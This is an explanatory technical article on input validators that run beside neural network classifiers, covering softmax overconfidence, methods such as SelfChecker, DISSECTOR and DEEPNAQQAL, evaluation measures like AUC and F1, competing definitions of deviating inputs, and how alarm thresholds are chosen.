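# Trained input validators for neural networks and the problem of choosing their alarm thresholds

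## How a validator works beside a trained network

An input validator is a model or procedure that runs beside a trained neural network, scores how normal each input looks, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It does not change the network, which is called the subject model. Engineers add validators because a network returns an answer for any input of the right size. A classifier trained on ten kinds of clothing will assign one of its ten labels even to a photograph of a dog or to static.

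### Layers, activations and softmax

A classifier maps an input, such as an image, to one label from a fixed list. The pixel values enter at the input layer and pass through a series of hidden layers to the output layer. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The weights are then fixed, so the activations at every layer depend only on the input.

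The output layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{f_l(x)}}$$

People often read a network's largest softmax probability as its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by five raises it to 0.99, although the order of the classes does not change.

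### Why a high softmax probability does not mean a familiar input

Softmax compares the classes with one another. Its formula has no term for "none of these" or for the distance between the input and the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute such high values to the exponential in the formula, which turns small increases in a logit into large changes in the output and so rarely produces a near-even spread over the classes.

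Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this effect can push a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to certainty. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside a single region. There each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$, at its own rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without bound and the top probability tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no region has two classes with identical weights, and it implies that no rescaling of the softmax output can fix the problem.

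The theorem also requires inputs of unlimited size, so it does not apply directly to real images, whose pixel values have a maximum, but the accompanying measurements do. A digit classifier had a mean top probability of 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing, and 1.000 on noise that the researchers had adjusted to raise its confidence.

*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) gives another cause, which the source it cites for the argument describes as more important than extrapolation. A network discards information as it computes its output, so two very different inputs can produce similar final-layer activations. If those activations are identical, nothing computed from the final layer can tell the inputs apart, which is one reason many validators also read earlier layers.

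The top probability is also often high when a network makes an ordinary mistake. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that 75% of its wrong predictions had a top probability above 70%. More recent classifiers produce even higher values. In *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, the median top probability on CIFAR-10 exceeds 0.99999, so a prediction at 0.99 is in the less confident half. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings against reading softmax as confidence from papers and talks dating back to 2016.

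The top softmax probability is still useful as a crude score. Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding was that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones, even when both probabilities are high. They proposed it as the baseline for better methods to beat.

### One image, from activations to alarm

Xiao and colleagues illustrate their validator, SelfChecker, with a handwritten 6. A digit classifier with three convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture) labels the image "1". SelfChecker reads the activations of each layer and finds the digit whose training images produced the most similar ones. The closest digit is 1 at the first layer and 6 at the second and third.

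The score is the share of layers that agree with the final prediction. If all three layers have a vote, that is one in three. The threshold is one half, so the validator raises an alarm. A handwritten 3 that the same classifier labels correctly yields 3, 3 and 2. Two layers of three agree, and there is no alarm. (The full system first searches for the combination of layers that votes best for each class.)

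Other validators compute different scores but follow the same sequence. SelfChecker computes a validity score, which is high when the input looks normal, and raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. A deviation score is high when the input looks abnormal, so a validator that uses one raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold. A majority vote has a natural cut-off, but most scores do not, so somebody has to choose one, usually on a held-out set of data that was not used in training.

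After an alarm, the surrounding system can reject the input and withhold the answer, pass the case to a person, or substitute another answer. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) give the example of a face-recognition system that calls for a human check of someone's identity. SelfChecker substitutes an answer by weighing the layers' votes. For the 6, the second and third layers already point to the right answer. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues defend substitution on the ground that people are not always available.

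Detecting a probable error is much easier than finding the correct answer, and SelfChecker's substitute answers changed accuracy only slightly. They raised it by about 0.14 percentage points on average on datasets with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on one with a hundred.

In a robot or a vehicle, the response to an alarm also has a deadline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every monitored condition, the signal, the threshold, the required response and its time limit, and who has the authority to resolve the event. An alarm that comes too late for a safe intervention is useless, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even a safe stop leaves the task unfinished.

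### Counting alarms

Researchers judge a validator by running it on inputs whose status they know and counting four outcomes. The counts below come from Xiao and colleagues' test of SelfChecker on a 20-layer network and 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The validator is meant to flag deviating inputs, which in this test are images that the subject model labels wrongly. Other authors define "deviating" differently.

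| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model wrong | 376 | 350 | 726 |
| Subject model right | 91 | 9,183 | 9,274 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- The detection rate (also true positive rate, or recall) is the share of deviating inputs that raise an alarm: 376 / 726 = 51.8%.
- The false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of normal inputs that raise one: 91 / 9,274 = 1.0%.
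- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 376 / (376 + 91) = 80.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which works out as 2 × 376 / (2 × 376 + 350 + 91) = 63.0%.

Plain accuracy is not on the list because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, a detector can score well by always guessing the larger group when one group is much larger than the other. SelfChecker's verdicts are right on 95.6% of these images, while a validator that never raised an alarm would be right on 92.7%.

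Precision and F1 both depend on how common deviating inputs are. If the subject model made a tenth as many errors while the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 80.5% to about 28%, because nearly all the false alarms would remain while most of the correct ones would disappear. An F1 score from a test set with many deviating inputs will therefore overstate how well a validator will perform where they are rare.

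There is also a trade-off between detecting errors and avoiding false alarms. Before raising an alarm, SelfChecker runs a second check, which among other things cancels the alarm if the substitute answer matches the original. Without this check, it caught 402 errors instead of 376 but raised 323 false alarms instead of 91. F1 is higher with the check (63.0% versus 55.4%), but it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital for which a missed error is far worse than a wasted minute might therefore prefer the version without the check.

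In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a driving system caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. This is a good result, but the test was small enough to call for caution. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 100 independent scenarios.

### AUC, which needs no threshold

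Unlike the measures so far, AUC does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deviating input ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% corresponds to guessing and 100% to perfect separation. Computing it requires the raw scores, not just counts of alarms.

In a small example, three normal inputs have validity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two deviating inputs have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each deviating input with each normal one gives six pairs. The deviating input has the lower score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

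If the validator raises an alarm for scores below 0.7, it catches both deviating inputs but also flags one normal input, for an F1 of 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches only one deviating input and still flags one normal input, so F1 drops to 50%. The AUC is 83% in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.7 would then flag every input.

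AUC stands for "area under the curve". The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area beneath it equals the ranking probability. Softmax confidence can therefore be misleading when read as a probability and still rank inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise 91% confidence, but its confidence scores still separated the noise from real digits with an AUC of 90%, because most of the digits scored even higher.

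A deployed system has to pick one point on the ROC curve, and the available points can be poor even when the AUC is respectable. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier, with the top softmax probability as its validity score, separated digits from letters with an AUC of 88%. At the threshold where 5% of digits raise a false alarm, 37% of letters raise no alarm.

### Retraining, and where validators came from

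The main alternative to a validator is to change the subject model itself. Hein and colleagues trained their digit classifier to give low confidence on noise. Its mean top probability fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on letters, which look more like digits. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes training on such stand-ins for unfamiliar data as widely adopted. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) alters the architecture and adds an extra class that provably becomes the top prediction far from the training data.

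All of these produce a new model, which somebody must test and deploy again. A validator leaves the old model in service, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) present *DISSECTOR*, their validator built on a network's internal layers, as fault tolerance. However, a validator does not improve the subject model's own answers. Xiao and colleagues also object, in their second paper, that no training set can include every possible disturbance. That is true, but the objection applies equally to a validator trained on examples of what it should catch.

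The early detector sub-networks were validators of this kind. Metzen and colleagues at Bosch built one to detect adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, deliberate changes that people cannot see but that make a classifier fail. They trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and generated an adversarial version of each training image. Then they froze the classifier's weights and trained a small network, branching off one of the classifier's inner layers, to tell the original images from the adversarial ones. The small network outputs a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the input is adversarial.

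On an even mix of originals and twins, where guessing would be right half the time, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Attackers who knew the detector and optimised against both the classifier and the detector reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance. Training the detector against such attackers raised its accuracy back above 70%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists several similar proposals from around the same time, including SafetyNet, which looks for unusual patterns of ReLU activations in late layers.

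Trained validators also draw on ordinary software practice. Programmers write checks that reject inputs outside a program's valid domain, and they place assertions between blocks of code to halt the program if a condition fails. The rule for a date or an account number fits on one line, but nobody can write such a rule for the pixels of a traffic sign. In *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead learned the assertions from data and inserted them between the layers of a pre-trained network, which needs no adaptation.

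*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, treats monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms and notes that Europe's aviation safety agency is still developing its standards for machine learning. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses a network's internal layers and aims to detect adversarial attacks and ordinary misclassifications as well as unfamiliar inputs.

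## What counts as a deviating input

Authors define a deviating input in at least four ways, and a validator can do well under one definition and badly under another. In the SelfChecker table above, an image counts as deviating if the subject model labels it wrongly. For Metzen and colleagues' detector, an image counts as deviating if somebody has altered it to fool the classifier.

### Four definitions

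Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ as the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training set, and everything outside it as out-of-distribution. This definition does not depend on the subject model, so two networks with the same training data have the same out-of-distribution inputs. Some out-of-distribution inputs belong to a class missing from the training data, such as a frog shown to a cat-and-dog classifier (novelty, or semantic shift). Others belong to a known class but look different because of rain, blur or a faulty sensor (covariate shift).

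An input can also be one that the subject model gets wrong. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true label and $f(x)$ is the model's answer, the model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

and inputs outside it are out-of-model-scope, or simply misclassified. This set belongs to one particular network and changes if somebody retrains it. DISSECTOR's division into within-inputs and beyond-inputs is close to this definition, and Guérin and colleagues list it among the error detectors.

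An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause an error. This definition depends on how the input was made, and authors disagree about how to classify such inputs. Guérin and colleagues treat adversarial images as a kind of out-of-distribution input, while *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* counts them among the in-distribution images that the model gets wrong.

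Finally, an input can have no valid meaning for the task. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input can still be unrealistic, such as a digitally altered image of a dog that looks very strange but is recognisable as a dog.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) separates invalid inputs from ambiguous ones. An input $x$ is invalid if $P(c \mid x)$, the probability that it really belongs to class $c$, is zero for every class, and ambiguous if that probability is positive for more than one class. A scrawl that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous by this definition, but it may fail Riccio and Tonella's test because nobody can label it confidently. Weiss and colleagues also point out that some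 authors call an image "invalid" because it is out-of-distribution, even when its class is obvious.

Engineers of safety-critical systems also use a written list of operating conditions, called the operational design domain, which may not match the training data. For a runway detector, *Unifying* checked 12,212 training images against the permitted ranges of aircraft position and attitude, found that only 64% fell within them, and removed the rest before training.

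### The definitions on four hard cases

"Yes" in this table means that the input counts as deviating.

| Case | Out-of-distribution | Misclassified | Adversarial | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred 7 that the model still labels 7 | Yes, if the training images were sharp | No | No | No |
| An ordinary, training-like digit that the model gets wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
| A shirt shown to a digit classifier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
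| A digit that no person can read | Depends on its origin | No true label to check against | Only if somebody altered it to cause an error | Yes |

It is hard to decide how blurred the 7 must be before it counts as a deviating input. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this problem with brightness. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The definition doesn't specify the factor at which the images leave the distribution, and a validator that flags them all at factor 2 will mostly reject images the classifier gets right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that engineers design networks to ignore changes of this kind, so it makes little sense to look for them in the network's predictions.

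Misclassified ordinary digits are also a common case. Guérin and colleagues' 34-layer network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as clearly in-distribution as an image can be. For this reason, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, labels every misclassified image as one to reject, wherever it came from. The same reasoning suggests leaving misclassified images out of the normal examples used to fit a validator. When Guérin and colleagues did this, one validator caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and its precision stayed at about 68%.

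A validator can miss an input even when the classifier cannot be right about it. Weiss and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and used its reconstruction error as the deviation score. It separated shirts and other clothing from the handwritten digits of MNIST with an AUC of about 100%. For digits shown to a clothing classifier, the AUC was 49%, no better than guessing. Their explanation is that a network that has learned to reproduce detailed clothing can also reproduce simple digits.

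Whether an unreadable digit counts as a deviating input depends largely on convention. Researchers conventionally treat the whole standard test set as in-distribution, including any illegible images. Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 MNIST test images with the most evenly spread softmax outputs and found that some were invalid. Such an image still has a label, so the subject model can be marked wrong on a digit that no person could identify.

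The right response to an alarm also depends on the definition of a deviating input. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the image shows an implant that was rare in the training data, the system should ask an expert. If the image is ordinary but contains too little information, a probability is a useful answer, and the patient can decide about further tests. If the image is not an ultrasound at all, the system should refuse to answer.

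### How the definition changes a validator's score

Guérin and colleagues measured how much two of the definitions differ. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flags every out-of-distribution image and nothing else, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. The test covered 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar image sets and two network architectures. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because it missed every error on familiar images. The rate was lower still for altered images, such as blurred or adversarial ones, and the network had labelled many of the flagged altered images correctly.

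The 93% also depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 novel ones. The perfect detector then catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 novel images, it catches 1,000 of 1,600, or 63%. When novel inputs are rare, even perfect out-of-distribution detection misses a large share of the errors.

The ranking of real validators can change with the definition of a deviating input. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 validators, using four network architectures and five training runs for each. The table gives the AUC of four validators on MNIST. MDSA measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training images in the predicted class.

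| Validator | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 96% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| DISSECTOR | 95% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Autoencoder | 62% | 95% | 84% | 100% |
| MDSA | 31% | 94% | 87% | 98% |

An AUC of 31% means that MDSA usually ranked ambiguous digits as more normal than ordinary ones. The training data included ambiguous digits, so this is not a failure if the aim is to find out-of-distribution inputs. For catching ambiguous digits, however, MDSA is worse than random guessing, while the plain softmax score is excellent. The researchers used small greyscale images to separate the causes of error cleanly, and the gaps may differ on richer data.

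Li and colleagues explain why a score computed from a classifier may not suit every definition of a deviating input. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 54%, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The opposite failure occurs with ordinary photographs of several objects. The network's labels for these are uncertain, and scores based on that uncertainty separate them from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 60%.

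Li and colleagues tested whether a better formula would help by training a linear classifier on a network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors don't have access to the unfamiliar images during training. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUC on the hardest comparison was more than five points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features.

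Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score validators on how well they detect the subject model's errors, which seems right for a validator meant to stop wrong answers. This scoring requires true labels. Its results also cover only the kinds of input in the test set, so Guérin and colleagues recommend including out-of-distribution images there.

### How the definition changes the threshold

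When somebody chooses a threshold on labelled examples, the definition behind the labels affects the result. Take four inputs to a digit classifier:

| Input | Validity score | Out-of-distribution? | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7, labelled correctly | 0.9 | No | No |
| An ordinary 4, labelled as 9 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| A blurred 7, labelled correctly | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| A shirt | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

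If the labels mark out-of-distribution inputs, a threshold of 0.6 flags only the blurred 7 and the shirt, for an F1 of 100%. If the labels mark misclassified inputs, the same threshold catches the shirt, misses the 4 and raises a false alarm on the blurred 7, so F1 is 50%. Although the scores haven't changed, the best threshold is now 0.8, which catches both errors with one false alarm, for an F1 of 80%.

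### Comparing validators with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella tested whether two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, match human judgements of which images are valid. Both validators reconstruct the image and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of deviation. Their alarm thresholds were set without human judgements. DAIV used the threshold that best separated the training data from a second dataset, which for MNIST was images of clothing. SelfOracle's threshold was set to give a false-alarm rate of 0.01% on data like the training set.

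The images came from five test generators, programs that produce images to expose a classifier's mistakes. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations steer a generative model, and DeepJanus edits the outline of a digit and redraws it. Each generator produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The four that could handle ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, produced 20 each. Every image was meant to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, but the subject model had labeled it as something else.

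The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two people judged each image, either labeling it or marking it as outside the task, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. On SVHN, the pairs agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images, depending on the generator, so human judgment was not a very reliable standard for that dataset.

The automated validators matched human judgement 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match, but their detailed counts look less favourable. The table pools these counts over the generators, so its percentages differ slightly from the paper's averages.

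| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that both people judged invalid | 19 of 478 | 70 of 366 | 6 of 70 |
| Of these, DAIV rejected | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Of these, SelfOracle rejected | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| DAIV's agreement with people | 67% | 70% | 91% |
| SelfOracle's agreement with people | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Agreement if a validator accepted everything | 96% | 81% | 91% |

Neither validator did better than accepting every image. Most of the images they correctly rejected on SVHN came from DeepJanus, whose black-and-white digits look nothing like house-number photographs. The validators rejected all but one of these digits, including 46 that people could read.

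On MNIST, 18 of the 19 invalid images came from DeepXplore, which had turned some digits almost completely white or black. Both validators accepted all 18 and rejected most of the readable DeepXplore digits, whose backgrounds were no longer pure black. These digits were unlike the training data, so the validators were right to reject them as out-of-distribution. Overall, SelfOracle rejected 107 (13%) of the 819 images that people considered valid, although its threshold was meant to give a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

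The study also found that generated images can be unreliable examples of the subject model's errors. A generator alters an image with a known label and keeps that label for the result. On SVHN, an average of only 38% of the valid images still matched their original label. One intended 5, for instance, had become a clear 1, so a model that classifies it as a 1 is right even though the generator records an error.

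### Learning validity from human labels

In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator directly on such human judgements. They took VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, froze its existing layers and trained a new output that labels an image valid or invalid. The examples came from Riccio and Tonella's study. Maryam and colleagues enlarged the ImageNet part to 480 images and recruited 96 more people to judge them. They used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. Because invalid examples were scarce, they added slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies, keeping only those that the subject model also misclassified.

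DEEPNAQQAL was compared with six other validators: DAIV, SelfOracle, the distance-based DeepSVDD and three language models that can read images (LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1). A second test, repeated for each generator, left that generator out of the training data and used only its images for testing. The figures are the share of images on which a validator agreed with people.

| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
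|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPNAQQAL, known generators | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| Best other validator | 83.4% (SelfOracle) | 79.2% (DeepSVDD) | 94.7% (DAIV) |
| DEEPNAQQAL, unseen generator | 96.0% | 81.9% | 92.9% |
| Best other validator | 83.0% (SelfOracle) | 79.5% (DeepSVDD) | 93.9% (DAIV) |

DEEPNAQQAL is the most accurate validator on images from known generators. Its lead over a policy of accepting every image is much smaller than its lead over other validators, since that policy would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. With an unseen generator, its average lead over the policy almost disappears on both datasets. But on SVHN images from DeepJanus, DEEPNAQQAL agreed with people 74% of the time without having trained on that generator, while accepting everything would give 61%. It lost most of this advantage by rejecting readable images from DLFuzz and Sinvad.

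The language models received a written definition of validity and no examples, because examples had made them worse in preliminary tests. GPT-5.1 reached 92% on ImageNet but only 78% on MNIST. In the unseen-generator test, it rejected about three quarters of the DLFuzz digits, all of which people had judged valid.

Labelling images by hand takes the most effort in this approach, so Maryam and colleagues also trained DEEPNAQQAL on a tenth of the training images. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. On MNIST, however, that tenth contains only about one invalid image before the altered copies are added, and the resulting accuracy of 96.7% is less than a point higher than accepting every image would give.

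## Sub-models trained on the network's internal layers

Wang and colleagues at Nanjing University presented DISSECTOR in 2020. Unlike DEEPNAQQAL, it trains without examples of deviating inputs. It adds new output layers to several internal layers of the subject model, trains them on the subject model's task, and checks how strongly they support the subject model's answer.

Wang and colleagues expected a network's intermediate predictions to grow more confident from layer to layer for a within-input, and to be confused for a beyond-input. DISSECTOR combines these predictions into one validity score.

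### Building the sub-models

A sub-model predicts the class from the activations of one internal layer. It consists of the original network's layers up to and including that one, unchanged, followed by a new output layer with one output per class. The new layer is needed because internal activations don't correspond to classes. For example, a neuron halfway through a digit classifier may respond to curved edges, but the network has no output at that point that turns this response into a prediction of the digit.

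Let $h_l(x)$ be the list of activations that input $x$ produces at layer $l$. With a single new output layer, the sub-model's class probabilities are

$$p^{(l)}(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_l\,h_l(x)+b_l\big)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $W_l$ and the constants $b_l$. With 512 activations in the layer and ten classes, that is 5,130 numbers, far fewer than the subject model has. The subject model's layers are frozen, so its predictions don't change, and the sub-model's prediction depends on what the subject model has computed so far. If training could also alter the earlier layers, the result would be a separate, shorter classifier, and its predictions would reveal much less about the subject model.

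Some layers are better places to attach a sub-model than others. Residual networks, such as ResNet-20, have shortcut connections that carry activations past some of the layers. A sub-model attached to a layer that a shortcut bypasses would miss part of what the later layers receive. Someone who knows the architecture therefore has to choose the layers, and *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) describes building DISSECTOR's sub-models as manual and time-consuming.

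In use, each image passes through the subject model once. This pass produces the model's final answer and the activations at each chosen layer, which the new output layers convert into one list of class probabilities per layer.

### From class probabilities to a validity score

Suppose that the subject model's final answer is class $c$. The validator now needs to know how far each sub-model supports $c$. According to Xiao and colleagues, DISSECTOR relies on the highest and second-highest class probabilities. A ratio of two probabilities captures the comparison:

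$$s_l=\frac{p^{(l)}_c}{p^{(l)}_c+p^{(l)}_r}$$

Here $r$ is the strongest rival, the most probable class other than $c$ at layer $l$. The score is above one half when the sub-model's own top guess is $c$, and below one half when it prefers another class. A weighted mean then combines the layers:

$$V=\frac{\sum_l w_l\,s_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

The weights $w_l$ grow with depth, so later layers have more influence. Xiao and colleagues list three types of growth that DISSECTOR's users can choose: linear, logarithmic and exponential.

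The table shows an example with two images, three sub-models and linear weights of 1, 2 and 3. The first number in each pair is the probability of the final class, and the second is the highest probability among the other classes.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, probabilities | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.05 | |
| Image A, layer score | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
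| Image B, probabilities | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.35 | |
| Image B, layer score | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

For image A, the calculation is (1 × 0.53 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.81. All three sub-models rank the final answer first. For image B, the first two rank a different answer first, and the third ranks the final answer first with low confidence. A threshold of 0.65 would flag B but not A.

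A vote like SelfChecker's would give A three layers out of three and B one out of three. The ratio retains more information, because a sub-model that assigns 0.40 to the final class and 0.41 to its rival contributes 0.49 instead of zero. The weighted mean can therefore separate many more inputs than a vote, which can take only a few values when there are few sub-models.

The ratio also discards some information. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p^{(l)}_c$ and putting in the softmax formula gives

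$$s_l=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_c-f_r)}}$$

where $f_c$ and $f_r$ are the sub-model's logits for the two classes. The other classes have disappeared. A sub-model that gives its two leading classes 0.60 and 0.20 scores 0.75, and so does one that gives them 0.06 and 0.02 and spreads the remaining 0.92 thinly over a hundred others. The second sub-model is close to having no opinion. This matters most for early layers of classifiers with many classes, where such flat outputs are more likely, and it is one practical reason to give those layers less weight.

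The choice of weights changes the scores of the same two images:

| Weights for layers 1, 2 and 3 | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic (0.69, 1.10, 1.39) | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Linear (1, 2, 3) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Exponential (1, 2, 4) | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Image A scores higher than image B in every row, but a threshold of 0.51 would flag B under the first three sets of weights and accept it under the last. Anyone who changes the weights therefore has to choose the threshold again.

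### Does confidence grow with depth?

Confidence on normal inputs should grow with depth, because each layer computes more abstract features than the one before, and training has shaped those features so that the final layer can separate the classes. An output layer attached near the start can use only edges and patches of colour, so it should make more mistakes and be less certain than one attached near the end.

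That argument applies to many deviating inputs too. In the example, image B's layer scores also rise with depth, from 0.31 to 0.61. The two images differ in how strongly the sub-models support the final answer, which is what the formula measures. An image that scores 0.95 at all three layers gets a validity score of 0.95 although its confidence never grows, while an image whose scores climb from 0.20 through 0.50 to 0.80 fits the premise but gets only 0.60.

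The validity score reflects growth in confidence across layers only through its weights. Layer scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a validity score of 0.77 with linearly increasing weights, while the same scores in reverse order give 0.63. With equal weights, both orders would give 0.70. The score therefore gives more weight to agreement in later layers, but it isn't strictly a test of whether confidence increases.

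The method therefore requires only that internal layers tend to agree with right answers more than with wrong ones, which is a weaker premise than the one Wang and colleagues state. Xiao and colleagues tested this weaker premise on four image datasets and three network architectures. They used SelfChecker, which infers a class at each layer without trained sub-models, and measured whether the layers agreed more with the final prediction when it was right. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every case, with a p-value of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁶.

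Such a low p-value rules out chance but doesn't show that the link is strong. Each of their test sets had 10,000 images, and with that many, a rank correlation of only about 0.1 would produce a p-value that small. The inferred classes also came from a different procedure than DISSECTOR's, so the result supports the sub-models only indirectly.

### Networks that lose the right answer

The main objection to the premise is that a network's last layers can turn a correct internal prediction into a wrong output. Kaya and colleagues call this overthinking and describe it as a prevalent weakness of deep networks. Xiao and colleagues took the idea for SelfChecker from this earlier work.

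Whether overthinking hurts DISSECTOR depends on where in the network it happens. If every sub-model predicts the right answer and only the final output is wrong, the sub-models all disagree with that output. The validity score is then very low, so the validator correctly raises an alarm and catches the error that overthinking caused.

If the network drops the right answer earlier, the result is less favourable. Suppose that a digit classifier labels a 9 as a 4, and that the sub-models give the following probabilities to 4 and 9:

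| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 4 (the final answer) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Probability of 9 (the true digit) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Layer score | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Confidence in the final answer grows at every layer, as the premise predicts for a within-input. Linear weights favour late layers, so the one sub-model that was right counts for less. The resulting validity score is 0.68, which is above a threshold of 0.65, and the mistake goes undetected. With equal weights, the score would be 0.56 and the same threshold would catch the mistake.

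Now suppose the image is really an untidy 4. The first sub-model mistakes it for a 9, and the later layers correct the mistake. The numbers in the table are the same, so the validity score is too. The score can reflect a change in prediction between layers, but not whether that change corrected an error or introduced one. Giving early layers more weight would reject both the misread 9 and the correctly read 4, and giving them less would accept both. The better choice depends on how often each kind of change occurs in the particular network, which can only be determined with labelled data.

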